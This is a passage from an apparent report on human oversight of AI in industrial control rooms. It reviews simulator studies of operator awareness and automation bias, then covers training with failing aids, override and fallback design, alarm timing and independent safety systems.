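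Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) give conflicting accounts of the same experiment in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*. They report in the abstract and conclusion that awareness rose with the AI, but in the results and discussion that it fell. The fall is more credible because it agrees with the answers to the live questions, for which Mietkiewicz and colleagues report statistical tests.

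Abbas and colleagues also tracked participants' eyes. During critical alarms, people with the AI looked more at its advice than at the procedures. Some used only the advice, some used only the procedures, and others checked one against the other. Within the AI group, people who followed the suggested values more closely had better awareness, which seems to contradict the comparison between groups. Perhaps the more capable participants were better at both. The result may also be due to chance, since Abbas and colleagues searched many pairs of measures for correlations above 0.4. With 25 people, unrelated measures reach that level about one time in 20, so a search through 190 pairs would turn up nine or ten by chance.

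The evidence on workload is also weaker than the papers' summaries suggest. Mietkiewicz and colleagues describe a noticeable reduction, but the overall score on a standard questionnaire did not differ significantly between the groups. Of its six parts, only frustration was lower with the AI. A later analysis of 41 participants, *Physiological Impact Assessment of Decision Support Systems on Control Room Operators* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2025), found that the AI group's pupils were 5 to 9 per cent smaller during critical alarms, which suggests less mental effort. Heart rate, skin temperature and sweating showed no significant difference.

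The 2025 analysis treats lower effort as a benefit, which it may be for an operator with 40 alarms on the screen. But an operator who has stopped thinking about the process also makes less effort, and pupil size alone can't distinguish the two cases. The lower scores on the live questions are a reason to take the second explanation seriously.

This experiment could not measure automation bias, because participants had no lasting wrong advice to reject. Abbas and colleagues treated the suggested values as ideal and measured performance partly by how closely people followed them. The AI came closest to a mistake in the nitrogen-supply scenario, where it first identified a control valve as the cause and corrected this after ten seconds. The results therefore mainly show how good advice affects people.

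The participants were mainly master's students in chemical engineering, with an average age of 25, and Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that these students had limited knowledge of control rooms. Students may gain more from step-by-step advice than experienced operators, who already know most of the steps. They also lack the manual skill that an operator with 20 years on a unit could lose, and they have no history of false alarms that would make them ignore a new one. An experienced operator might also recognise a wrong diagnosis that a student would accept. An older nuclear experiment that Abbas and colleagues cite has the same limitation, because its participants were 32 graduate students. A decision aid cut their errors by 25 per cent, but the researchers did not measure situation awareness.

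### Predicting who will fail

Control rooms already log which screens operators open and which alarms they acknowledge. Amazu and colleagues used such logs from the simulator to predict which operators would fail, hoping that a plant could offer help in time. They fitted a Bayesian network, which represents how each measurement depends on others, and a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the measurements into a probability.

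Both models give everyone at least a 94 per cent chance of success in the easiest scenario. For the other two, the estimated chances are:

| Support | Nitrogen supply: network | Nitrogen supply: regression | Alarm flood: network | Alarm flood: regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary alarms, paper procedures | 69% | 79% | 22% | 31% |
| Prioritised alarms, paper procedures | 87% | 84% | 52% | 38% |
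| Prioritised alarms, on-screen procedures | 86% | 87% | 36% | 43% |
| The same, plus AI advice | 91% | 89% | 31% | 45% |

The network and the regression rank the groups differently for the alarm flood. The network estimates that people did best with prioritised alarms and paper, and that the AI group did worse than both other groups with prioritised alarms. The regression estimates that the AI group did best, but its ranking deserves less weight because it treats the group as a number from 1 to 4 with a single coefficient. This pushes its estimates steadily up or down from one group to the next, so it has difficulty representing a peak in the second group.

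Participants' ratings also give paper procedures some support. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues report in *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* that the group with prioritised alarms and paper rated its procedures slightly more helpful than the other groups rated theirs. Still, the network's result is not firm evidence against the AI. If 52 and 31 per cent were plain success rates in groups of 23 and 21, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in seven.

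The network classified 89.5 per cent of cases correctly. About 72 per cent of the test cases were successes, so always predicting success would have been that accurate. Predicting failure in every alarm flood and success everywhere else would have been about 82 per cent accurate, judging by the network's estimates in the table. Data on the operators' behaviour therefore added perhaps seven percentage points of accuracy beyond what the scenario alone would give.

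Some of the measurements also come too late to help. The alarm count covers the whole session and rises as the plant gets out of control. In the reactor scenario, "response time" means the time of the last action before the temperature shot up, which is close to the failure. A supervisor needs a prediction after five minutes, based on what the operator has done by then, and the paper does not test one.

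The time to an operator's first action did not help either model predict failure, even though faster reactions were among the AI's clearest benefits. So a supplier that advertises faster reactions has not yet shown that its product prevents accidents.

### Working operators at an ethylene plant

*How Good Are Techniques For Handling Abnormal Situations?*, published in Chemical Processing, describes a simulator study of older, conventional automation with eleven operators. Ron Besuijen, a training specialist at a Canadian ethylene producer, wrote it with co-authors from a university and a consultancy. The operators all ran the same process in their normal jobs and had between a few months and 30 years of experience, with an average of about seven years.

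Each scenario began when a refrigeration compressor stopped. The operator had to isolate the plant by closing valves, stopping pumps and burning off excess gas in a flare. During this work, the operator also had to find a valve that stayed open although the display showed it as closed. Upset automation, which puts the plant into a safe state, reduced the operator's work from about 120 control moves to eight. "Smart" alarms, which adapt to the state of the plant, reduced alarms from about 250 to five.

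Operators reported a lower workload with both the automation and the smart alarms. The plant flared less gas with the automation, but about the same amount with the smart alarms. The authors counted the gas flared until the operator found the faulty valve, so less flaring probably means in part that operators found it sooner. The automation seems to have freed them to look for the one thing it could not handle. This result, from people who do the job, is the opposite of what the out-of-the-loop argument would suggest.

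Several conditions in the study favored the automation, though. The automation never failed. The researchers told the operators beforehand that a valve would malfunction, so nobody had the chance to be complacent about valves. The site had also used this automation for about 20 years, so the comparison took away a tool the operators were used to. The same benefit might not appear in the first month after an installation.

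The published accounts also differ. The article describes four scenarios and two types of alarm, while the abstract of the journal paper, *Impact of alarm management and automation on abnormal operations* (2022), gives six scenarios and three types. The article may leave out the middle type. The abstract also says alarm management affected workload and performance, without separating the two, so the article's more specific finding on flaring is the better guide.

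### Do explanations help people reject wrong advice?

Neither simulator experiment can show whether explanations help. In the formaldehyde plant experiment, the AI named the fault and its possible consequences along with the steps to take, but no group received the steps alone. Participants who rated the AI easier to understand had better awareness. That could mean the explanations informed them, or that people who understood the plant better also found the explanations clearer.

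Two older experiments with members of the public, outside industry, had different results. In 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. In 2023, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations can reduce overreliance when they make the answer much easier to check than to work out, for instance in a difficult maze. Explanations could plausibly meet that condition for machinery, too. An operator can check "The controller is in automatic mode, but the nitrogen flow is only 1 m³/h" against a flow meter, but no gauge in the plant shows the right percentage for "Vibration contributed 60 per cent to this score".

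Explanations also have to leave operators willing to accept good advice. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 950 are right. Without explanations, operators reject 15 of the 50 wrong ones and 20 of the right ones. With explanations, they reject 25 of the wrong ones but also 60 of the right ones. A supplier could truthfully report that explanations helped operators reject 10 more wrong recommendations, but operators also rejected 40 more right ones.

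An industrial test of whether explanations help operators catch wrong advice would need to give working operators both right and wrong advice, with and without explanations, and not tell them which advice is wrong. It should also record how long they take, since an explanation that takes two minutes to check is no use when the operator must act within one. Until someone runs such a test, buyers have little reason to expect an "explainable" AI to protect against wrong advice.

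### What a single session cannot show

Participants in the formaldehyde experiment used the AI for less than an hour in total. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) explains why such a result may not last. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithms that assist people, most of them in medicine, and found that only 51 dealt with changes in behaviour over repeated use.

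Their method separates effects that a short trial mixes together. Write $Y(\text{past},\text{now})$ for the average result, with 1 for work with the AI and 0 for work without it. $Y(0,1)$ is then the result of people who use the AI for the first time, and $Y(1,0)$ that of people who have just lost it after using it regularly. In this simplified notation, the four effects are:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{immediate effect} &= Y(0,1)-Y(0,0)\\
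\text{habituation effect} &= Y(1,1)-Y(0,1)\\
\text{skilling effect} &= Y(1,0)-Y(0,0)\\
\text{global effect} &= Y(1,1)-Y(0,0)
\end{aligned}$$

The global effect is the sum of the immediate effect and the habituation effect. Here are invented figures for operators who look for pump faults:

| Operators | Faults found, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Never had the AI | 70 |
| First day with the AI | 85 |
| After six months with the AI | 76 |
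| AI switched off after six months | 62 |

A one-day trial would show a gain of 15 faults. After six months the gain is only six, because habituation has reduced it by nine. In this example people have become complacent, but habituation can also be positive if they learn when to trust the AI. The skilling effect is minus eight, and a plant could use it to measure the loss of manual skill that Bainbridge described.

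A common shortcut is to switch the AI on and off at random from case to case. Wang and Baiocchi show that this can bias the results, because people who have already used the AI may work differently when it is off. With these figures, such a trial after six months might compare 76 faults with close to 62 and show a gain of up to 14, more than twice the true gain.

One proposed trial design gives some people the AI throughout, gives others no AI, and has the rest start or stop using it at different times. A single plant with 20 operators is too small for precise results, and nobody should remove a forklift's protective braking for the sake of a trial. But several plants adopting the same fault detector could introduce it in different months and test every operator in a simulator each quarter, with the detector on and off. The method assumes that the algorithm stays the same during the trial,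 so a software update halfway through would make the results harder to interpret.

Operators also need time to see the AI make mistakes. If one in 200 of a model's recommendations is bad and an operator sees ten in a session, there is only about a 5 per cent chance that the session includes a bad one. Over 100 shifts with ten recommendations each, the operator would see about five. The timing of the mistakes also matters. Wang and Baiocchi cite experiments in which people relied too little on an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes early on. Two operators with identical detectors could therefore develop quite different habits because one of them happened to get a run of false alarms in the first week.

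### When heavy reliance is right

Some people would object that much of this worry is misplaced. If the AI is right more often than the operator, the operator should follow it, and will make things worse by insisting on independent judgement. The definition of complacency already allows for this, because a very reliable system may need little checking.

The arithmetic is on the objection's side. Let $p$ be the share of the AI's advice that is right, $h$ the share of its wrong advice that the operator replaces with something right, and $f$ the share of its right advice that the operator replaces with something wrong. The operator's interventions improve on the AI alone only if

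$$(1-p)\,h > p\,f$$

If the AI is right 95 per cent of the time ($p=0.95$), an operator who corrects half of its mistakes will still do more harm than good by wrongly overriding more than about 2.6 per cent of its good advice. Few people are that selective without extra information. At Yokkaichi, an operator who intervened whenever a valve movement looked odd would probably have made control worse.

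But an AI that is more accurate than the operator overall can still be less accurate in some conditions. Suppose the AI is right 95 per cent of the time overall but only 40 per cent of the time at low load, which accounts for one case in 20. The operator is right 80 per cent of the time at any load. An operator who always follows the AI gets 95 per cent right. One who follows it except at low load, and uses their own judgement there, gets 97 per cent right. To do this, the operator only needs to know that the AI is weak at low load.

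The operator may also have evidence that the AI lacks, such as a smell of hot oil or a colleague's remark that someone changed the sensor yesterday. The inequality also gives every mistake the same weight, though mistakes often differ in severity. A forklift driver who sees a pedestrian should brake at once, however good the camera is, because waiting for the truck to brake itself could kill the pedestrian, while braking early only delays the driver by a second or two.

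Operators are right to rely heavily on the AI when it has proved more accurate than they are in the present conditions, they have no additional evidence against it, and a mistake in one direction would not be much worse than a mistake in the other. The ethylene plant's automation probably met these conditions during a compressor trip. It made more than a hundred routine moves, which left the operators time to find a valve that the display showed incorrectly.

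Even if an operator is right to leave the column to the AI on each of 1,000 shifts, they may end up unable to run it when the AI is down. A plant that relies on manual control as its fallback therefore has a reason to have operators practise it, even if the AI would do slightly better during those hours. Practice is much less necessary at a plant that can shut down safely without its operators.

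## How operators are trained to work with embedded AI

Practicing manual control keeps operators able to run the column, but neither that practice nor a general course on how AI works teaches them when to stop trusting the AI.

### General courses and training on one machine

A general course explains how a model learns from examples, what drift is, and why most alarms from a good detector can be false. Training on a specific machine, such as the fictional AC-75 compressor, covers what the machine's AI controls, where the AI misses faults, and how to tell when the AI has failed.

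An operator who has taken only the general course knows that models have limits but doesn't know the limits of the model in their machine. An operator who has had only the machine training may know every line of the disclosure page and still see no reason to worry when the plant moves the compressor into a dusty room, because the page doesn't mention dust.

An employer with only one hour for training should use it to teach operators about their machine. CISA instead starts with AI fundamentals and threat modelling (working out how somebody could attack or mislead a system), which seems better suited to engineers than to pump operators. A general course may still help with the EU's AI literacy duty, which a later chapter covers. *What Do We Tell Drivers* (Casner, 2019) draws on research with pilots and drivers to propose standards for what drivers of partly automated cars should know. A similar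 standard for forklifts with person detection could list what every driver has to know and let each manufacturer fill in its own figures.

### Practising with an aid that fails

Experiments in Berlin, using engineering students and an older kind of automation, tested whether it is enough to warn people that automation can fail. In one, *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008), 24 students supervised a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft cabin, in which valves leaked or jammed and sensors failed. An automated aid raised an alarm, named the fault and listed the steps for fixing it, which the students carried out themselves. They could check the aid against tank levels, flow rates and graphs, but each reading appeared only after a mouse click and vanished after ten seconds, so the researchers could record which readings each student checked.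 The students also had to do two side tasks at the same time.

The students first spent four hours learning to find and manage faults by hand. On another day they trained with the aid, after a warning that it could fail and that they should cross-check it. It worked perfectly during this training for half of them, but for the others it failed to report two out of ten faults, and the experimenter told them which faults they had detected. Everyone then worked for 100 minutes, during which 14 faults occurred. The aid missed the tenth and the thirteenth and misdiagnosed the last.

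At the first missed alarm, 80 per cent of the students who had only been warned failed to notice the fault in time, compared with 18 per cent of those who had also experienced missed alarms in training. These percentages match eight of ten people and two of 11, so the size of the effect is very uncertain, although chance alone would rarely produce such a gap. Those trained with missed alarms had also checked about a third more readings per minute while the aid was silent. The warning may have helped, since there was no unwarned group for comparison, but on its own it was clearly a poor substitute for experiencing missed alarms in training.

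By the second missed alarm, the groups were almost equal, at 22 and 18 per cent. The first group had apparently learned from one real miss what the others learned in training, but in a plant the first real miss could lead to an accident.

The training made no difference to whether students followed the wrong diagnosis. Overall, 74 per cent did, split almost equally between the groups. Most of them had not looked at every reading they needed to check the diagnosis, but about a fifth had and followed it anyway.

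Bahner, Hüper and Manzey ran a version of this experiment in which some trainees met wrong diagnoses instead of missed alarms. They report that those trainees later checked diagnoses more thoroughly than trainees who had only been warned, but did not look at the plant any more often while the aid reported no fault. The trainees learned to distrust the aid's diagnoses but went on trusting its alarms. A pump operator who has practised only with false alarms may therefore be no better prepared for a detector that misses a fault.

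Better checking does not guarantee fewer errors. *Misuse of automation*, a larger follow-up by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, tested 88 students, half of whom saw the aid give a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. When the aid was wrong at the end, 2 of those 44 students followed it, compared with 9 of the 44 who had never seen it fail. Whether the aid had been right five or 20 times beforehand made no significant difference.

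Only 9 of these 44 inexperienced students (20 per cent) followed the wrong advice, compared with 74 per cent in the earlier experiment. One of several differences between the experiments may help explain the gap. Reichenbach and colleagues admitted only people who had passed a 45-minute test of finding and managing faults without the aid. The students without failure experience whose checking they tracked looked at 92 per cent of the relevant readings, compared with an average of 60 per cent in the earlier study. Perhaps people who can diagnose a fault on their own are more willing to check a diagnosis. If so, manual practice protects a plant against bad advice as well as against an AI that stops working.

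The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, which Manzey co-wrote, is more pessimistic. It concludes that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions" and that it affects experts as well as beginners. The Berlin results fit this if "prevented" means eliminated, since two people followed the wrong advice even after experiencing failures. Of the 11 people who followed it in total, five had looked at everything they needed, but four of those five seem not to have taken in what they saw.

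All of this comes from one laboratory and one simulated system, and the researchers tested people within hours of the failures, whereas a plant needs the effect to last for months. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, report a second experiment on failure experience, but it matches the one with 88 students so closely that it should not count as a separate confirmation. Their other experiment, with 56 students, compared three aids. Participants had trouble returning to manual control only with the most automated aid, which carried out the repair itself once they agreed, but complacency appeared with all three. Every operator therefore needs practice at checking, while manual practice matters most where the AI acts on the process, as at Yokkaichi.

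### A procedure for invalid output

CISA wants staff to check the AI's output against other evidence, keep the skills to work without the AI, and know what to do when its output is invalid. The agencies do not specify how often operators should practise or how well they must perform, and they leave the employer to write the procedure.

Take an invented tank that heats a liquid from 20°C to 70°C with steam. An AI controller reads the tank's temperature sensor and moves the steam valve. A second sensor sits on the outlet pipe, and the AI does not use it. The procedure could be this short:

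1. If the steam flow changes and the feed has not, compare the tank sensor with the pipe sensor.
2. If they differ by more than 3°C, ask the field operator for a reading with a hand-held thermometer.
3. If that reading agrees with the pipe sensor, switch the AI off and set the steam valve by hand. Do not use the conventional controller, because it reads the same tank sensor.
4. Call maintenance, and write down the time and all three readings.

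Step 3 matters because CISA wants AI-enabled processes to be able to revert "to traditional automation or manual", and in this case the traditional automation would repeat the same error.

### One simulator session

Starting at minute 10, the instructor makes the tank sensor read low by an additional 0.2°C each minute. The AI adds steam to hold the reading at 70°C, so the real temperature rises while the displayed temperature stays on target. The product spoils at 78°C, and a separate safety system with its own sensor cuts off the steam at 85°C. The trainee knows none of this and must also fill in a log and answer a telephone.

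This example shows what might happen if a trainee forgets part of step 3. The figures ignore heat losses and the short delay before the tank responds.

| Minute | Real temperature | Tank sensor | Steam, kg/h | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70°C | 70°C | 1,000 | The drift begins |
| 25 | 73°C | 70°C | 1,060 | The trainee notices that steam is up 6 per cent with the same feed |
| 30 | 74°C | 70°C | 1,080 | The pipe sensor and the hand-held thermometer both show 74°C |
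| 35 | 75°C | 70°C | 1,100 | The trainee switches the AI off, and the conventional controller takes over |
| 40 | 76°C | 70°C | 1,120 | Steam is still rising, so the trainee takes the valve and sets 1,000 kg/h |
| 50 | 70°C | 62°C | 1,000 | The tank sensor sets off a low-temperature alarm |

The steam flow offers a further check that needs no thermometer. With the feed unchanged, the rise in temperature is proportional to the steam, so at minute 30

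$$T = 20 + 50\times\frac{1{,}080}{1{,}000} = 74\,^{\circ}\mathrm{C}$$

The alarm at minute 50 is the hardest moment. The trainee has done the right thing, but the screen now shows a cold tank. Adding steam in response will overheat the product after all. The trainee has to leave the valve where it is, rely on the pipe sensor and ignore the alarm until maintenance replaces the tank sensor.

In the debriefing, the instructor lays the real temperature over the trainee's trend and asks what the pipe sensor showed at minute 30. Reichenbach and colleagues asked their students similar questions, because clicking on a reading does not prove that someone took it in. The instructor and trainee then discuss why switching the AI off changed nothing, and the trainee repeats the last 15 minutes.

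If every training session includes a failure, operators will learn to expect one and may start overriding good control. Some sessions should contain an odd-looking valve movement that turns out to be correct, and some should contain nothing unusual. To choose the failures, *Framing Automation and Human Error* (van Paassen, Landman and colleagues, 2024) proposes sorting automation errors using the division of human behaviour into skill, rule and knowledge. The tank session draws on all three: steady manual control of the valve, use of the written procedure, and enough understanding of heat to doubt a reading that looks perfect. Trainees also need time to experiment. Bainbridge (1983) observed that operators who work out for themselves how to control a plant build up ideas about how it behaves, and use them when they need a new strategy.

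Simulators can also make trainees trust automation too much. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025), which covers autonomous ships, reports that simulator training can foster "implicit trust", partly because instructors prepared the settings and trainees rarely questioned them. An instructor could counter this by sometimes starting an exercise with the AI in the wrong mode and expecting the trainee to notice.

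Some training now uses AI as the instructor. The nuclear platform described in *iFAN Ecosystem* (2026) links a virtual-reality model of a plant to a reactor simulator, and a chatbot guides trainees as they work. This lets people practice where training on real equipment would be dangerous or very expensive. But trainees get no practice at rejecting advice if the chatbot is always right, so some sessions should run without the chatbot.

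A plant with one compressor will not buy a simulator, but it could print three trend charts from its own records, including one from the week before a fault, and ask operators which chart would lead them to check the machine.

### When the AI reports its own uncertainty

Some models output an uncertainty estimate with each prediction, and operators have to learn to interpret that too. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) discusses a model that predicts how hydrogen spreads after a leak. The paper advises operators to treat a very uncertain prediction cautiously and to trigger a safety barrier rather than wait. It argues that this adds no risk because an independent emergency shutdown system remains in place.

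That advice is sound if the barrier is a fan. If the barrier is a shutdown of the whole plant, a model that is often unsure will cause many needless shutdowns, and operators will come under pressure to wait. The paper recommends that operators ideally be involved in development from the start. Where that is impractical, it recommends either training or extra software that flags unreliable predictions. The software is probably the better choice for most plants because it helps new operators from their first shift.

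### What employers do now

No survey measures how many operators get training on the AI inside their machines. The closest evidence concerns training in general and comes from the large German employee survey described earlier. *Digital Transformation and the Changing World of Work (DiWaBe 2.0)* (Arntz, Baum and colleagues, 2025) reports no difference between AI users and non-users in taking part in continuing training. This does not show that AI users go untrained, but if employers routinely sent people on a course when AI arrived, users should have taken part more often. Most of this AI use is informal, so in many cases the employer had no occasion to offer a course. Installing a new machine does provide one.

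The *KI-Monitor*, a December 2024 survey by the German statutory accident insurer VBG, covers AI that companies introduced deliberately. VBG surveyed 1,000 employees in sectors where AI was already common. Where AI was in systematic use, just under a quarter of employees said their company had comprehensive rules for it. Where the company was still planning to use AI, 8 per cent had any internal rules to turn to. VBG concludes that companies write their rules after introducing AI or never write them. The claim that some never do may be too strong, because some companies without comprehensive rules may have a short page that would serve an operator well. Rules may plausibly come after introduction, though companies still planning to use AI have time to write them before they start.

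In one survey, only 36 per cent of employees in companies that had already introduced AI thought staff were sufficiently informed or trained to use it effectively. The survey mostly covered technologies such as chatbots, speech processing and cloud services, so this figure is of limited use for judging training on industrial equipment such as pumps. The answers about what employees want to learn are more relevant. Among employees whose companies used or planned to use AI, 66 per cent wanted information about the specific applications in their own company, and 55 per cent wanted information about the effects on safety and health.

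### Contractors and the night shift

Suppose a supplier's engineer explains the new pump detector one morning at a plant with 20 operators in five crews. The session reaches the crew on duty and perhaps one more, and the rest get a handout. If the plant slows its pumps at night, as in the earlier example, the detector is least reliable on the night shift, when the fewest engineers are available to answer questions. Night-shift operators therefore need the training most, but they are also the most likely to miss it.

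The employer has to train the operators who miss the supplier's session, because the supplier usually leaves within a few days. One operator from each crew could attend the session and then train the others at the machine during their own shift. The employer should test the last crew trained as well as the first, since details get lost each time someone passes them on.

Contractors need different training depending on their work. A technician who replaces a sensor needs to know that a new type of sensor can cause the AI to make errors, and whom to tell about the change, but not how to run the AI. An agency forklift driver may come from a warehouse where the trucks brake automatically for pedestrians to one where they only sound a warning. The agency can teach driving, but only the site's staff know what its trucks do, so they should brief the driver before the first trip.

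### Retraining after an update

A yearly refresher is a poor fit for software that can change in any month. The employer could tie retraining to the kind of change instead:

| What changed | What operators get before the new version goes live |
|---|---|
| A security patch, with the same model | A line in the shift log |
| An error rate moved by more than a fifth in any operating condition | A ten-minute briefing for every crew, then the test questions on limits |
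| Alarm wording or screen layout | A briefing at the machine |
| The AI now carries out something it used to recommend | A simulator session that includes stopping it |
| The fallback | Each operator carries it out once |

A ten-minute briefing for 20 operators takes three hours and 20 minutes of working time, which costs far less than one failed pump. The fourth row requires more than a briefing because of the Berlin results. Operators who have learned to check a model's recommendations have not necessarily learned to watch what it does without being asked. Changes at the site, such as a new liquid, a higher top speed or a different make of sensor, should also count, even if the software stays the same.

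### What training cannot fix

*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, traces automation bias to users, technical design and organisations. Training mainly affects users. If a tank's screen does not show whether the AI or the conventional controller is moving the valve, even a well-trained operator has to guess.

Trained operators can still make errors when using the screens in digital nuclear control rooms. *Quantifying Interface-Procedure Coupling Risks in Digital Nuclear Control Rooms* (2026) examines errors that occur when an interface does not fit a written procedure because of mismatched meanings or a misleading layout. In simulator tasks that involved verifying plant values, confusion over meaning accounted for 27.3 per cent of interface-induced errors. The study is about digital displays, not AI. A plant could train its operators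 on every confusing label or change the labels.

Organizations often choose training because it costs less in the short term. In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) extend Bainbridge's idea of an irony, a solution that makes the problem worse, to their own field's reliance on training and procedures. An operator who has to remember 12 exceptions for one screen has less attention left for the process, and adding another exception reduces it further.

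Before ordering a course, plant managers can check whether a perfectly trained operator would have both the information and the time to act. With the drifting tank sensor, the operator would have both, because they can check the pipe sensor and have 40 minutes before the product spoils. If a forklift camera misses a pedestrian at 2.4 metres, even a perfectly trained operator would not have both, so the warehouse needs a barrier or a slower truck.

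## How oversight and override work during operation

A trained operator needs information, time and the authority to act, and how much of each depends on when they get involved. A person can approve each of the AI's actions beforehand, supervise the AI and intervene when necessary, or review its record afterwards. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls these arrangements by their common names, human "in the loop", "on the loop" and "over the loop".

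### Approval, supervision and review

Take an invented chemical vessel in which an AI controller holds the temperature by moving a cooling valve. The person who oversees it needs the following:

| | Approval before each action | Supervision with power to intervene | Review afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | The proposed valve position, the reason for it, and a temperature reading from a sensor the AI does not use | Which controller is active, what it is doing, and an early enough alarm | A log of readings, actions and results, including days without alarms |
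| Time | Enough to check each proposal before it is due | Enough to notice, diagnose and act before harm occurs | Hours or days, but less than it takes for the mistake to recur |
| Skill | Judging whether the move suits the state of the vessel | Diagnosing faults and running the vessel by hand | Knowledge of the process, and enough statistics to tell a pattern from chance |
| Authority | To refuse, even if production slows | To stop the AI without asking | To change its limits or take it out of service |

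Approval gives a person the most control if there are few enough proposals to check. At Yokkaichi, operators had adjusted the valves about every 15 minutes, which left time to think. A controller that proposes a move every 20 seconds makes 1,440 proposals in an eight-hour shift, and an operator who spends ten seconds on each will spend half the shift checking them. The designer must decide what happens if nobody answers. If a proposal takes effect after 30 seconds without an answer, the operator is supervising the controller rather than approving its moves.

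Kevin Baum and Johann Laux define oversight more strictly. In their taxonomy, which *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) adopts, a person whose approval the process requires is part of the process, while an overseer stands outside it and can correct it. Someone who routinely approves everything provides no oversight. But an operator who refuses a dangerous proposal has surely exercised some oversight, even if the taxonomy classifies that operator as part of the process.

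Supervision takes less of the operator's time than approving each action, but it relies on attention, which fades when little happens. Review can cover thousands of actions but comes too late to save a batch that has already overheated. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends combining these arrangements according to what is at stake. For example, the AI might move a valve by up to five percentage points on its own and need approval for anything larger, while an engineer reviews its record each week.

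### How much time an alarm leaves

Suppose the vessel must not exceed 95°C, and a fault makes it warm by 3°C a minute. The time between an alarm and the limit is

$$t=\frac{T_{\text{limit}}-T_{\text{alarm}}}{r}$$

where $r$ is the rate of warming. An alarm at 90°C leaves 100 seconds, and an alarm at 80°C leaves five minutes. Say the operator needs 30 seconds to notice the alarm, 90 seconds to diagnose the fault and 60 seconds to act, or three minutes in all. With the later alarm, the vessel passes its limit while the operator is still working out what is wrong, and it reaches 99°C before he or she has finished. With the earlier one, the operator finishes at 89°C. Both designs have an alarm, a trained person and an override button, but human oversight is real only in the second.

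The latest workable alarm is at 86°C, which leaves no margin. If the vessel keeps warming for a minute after the operator restores the cooling, the alarm has to come at 83°C. But a plant can't set every alarm very low. If this vessel normally runs at 78°C and swings by three degrees, an alarm at 80°C will sound in ordinary operation, and the crew will learn to ignore it. An alarm based on the predicted time to the limit avoids many of these unnecessary alarms. Set to five minutes, it sounds at 80°C if the vessel is warming by 3°C a minute, but at 90°C if it is warming by 1°C a minute. It needs a steady estimate of the rate, and averaging out the noise takes some seconds.

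The plant could also slow the AI down. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) suggests reducing the speed or scope of an AI's decisions to what a human supervisor can follow. If a fixed limit on the cooling valve keeps the AI from warming the vessel by more than 1°C a minute, the operator has five minutes to act even after the alarm at 90°C. The limit protects against the AI's mistakes but not against a failed coolant pump, which may warm the vessel faster.

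### Designing the override

Before intervening, an operator has to know what is controlling the valve. The label "AUTO" is inadequate when it could mean either the AI or the conventional controller. The screen should show the active mode (AI, conventional, manual or safe state) next to the temperature. The displayed mode should come from the controller that drives the valve, not from the last button someone pressed, because a command can fail.

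The handover itself can disturb the process. Suppose the AI has the cooling valve 60 per cent open, the vessel is 5°C above its target, and the operator switches to a conventional controller. Leaving out the derivative term, that controller opens the valve by $u=K_p e+I$, where $e$ is the number of degrees above target and $I$ is the part that builds up from past error. With $K_p=2$, the error contributes 10 points. If $I$ still holds a value of 25 from the last time the controller ran, the valve drops to 35 per cent and a hot vessel loses much of its cooling. To prevent the jump, the software should reset $I$ at the moment of handover:

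$$I=u_{\text{AI}}-K_p e=60-2\times 5=50$$

When another controller takes over from the AI, it starts from the AI's last valve position so that the valve doesn't jump. Engineers call this bumpless transfer. When that position is wrong, the new controller corrects it only gradually. If the AI has nearly closed the valve on a hot vessel, for example, the operator should open it by hand or go straight to the safe state.

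Some handovers can start earlier. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes a design for power grids in which operators get an alarm in advance when the AI has low confidence in its action. This gives them time to prepare if the AI's confidence is low when it makes mistakes, but a model fed by a drifting sensor may be wrong with high confidence.

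The right fallback depends on what has failed. If the AI behaves oddly but separate sensors agree, the conventional controller is probably enough. If the sensors disagree, the operator needs manual control and an independent reading, as with the drifting tank sensor. If the vessel is near its limit, or nobody knows the cause, it should go to its safe state, with the heating off and the cooling fully open. Other machines need a different safe state, since stopping a pump that cools something else could be dangerous. CISA recommends that plants also set thresholds for falling back to non-AI systems, such as when the AI's output drops below a performance or safety limit. If the software applies these thresholds automatically, the fallback does not depend on someone noticing the problem.

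After an override, the AI has to stay off. MCAS moved the stabilizer again five seconds after the 737 pilots had corrected it, and in Western Australia two autonomous trucks drove forward as operators tried to board. On the vessel, a restart, a software update or a remote command from the supplier should not turn the AI back on. Someone at the panel should have to do that deliberately, and the next shift should see on the screen who switched it off and why. A technician about to reach into the machinery also needs a physical lock on the power supply, because these measures are not enough protection.

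### A safety system that depends on neither

The three minutes in the example is a typical response time. Some responses will take longer, for instance when the operator is on the telephone or dealing with another alarm. A separate safety system should therefore cut the heating before 95°C, whether or not anyone has noticed the problem. It needs its own sensor, logic and means of cutting the heating, and the AI must not be able to change its settings or bypass it.

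Invented figures illustrate how much depends on keeping the safety system separate from the AI and the alarm. Suppose the AI loses control of the vessel once a year, the operator fails to recover it one time in ten, and the safety system fails one time in 100. If these failures are independent, the vessel exceeds its limit about once in 1,000 years. Suppose instead that the AI, the alarm and the safety system share a single temperature sensor, and its false readings cause half of the losses of control. In those cases no alarm sounds and nothing cuts the heat, so the vessel exceeds its limit about once every two years. A better AI or more operator training would do little to reduce that rate.

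The operator still matters because an emergency shutdown can spoil a batch and strain the equipment. An operator who restores the cooling at 89°C prevents both, but no one's life has to depend on the operator doing so.

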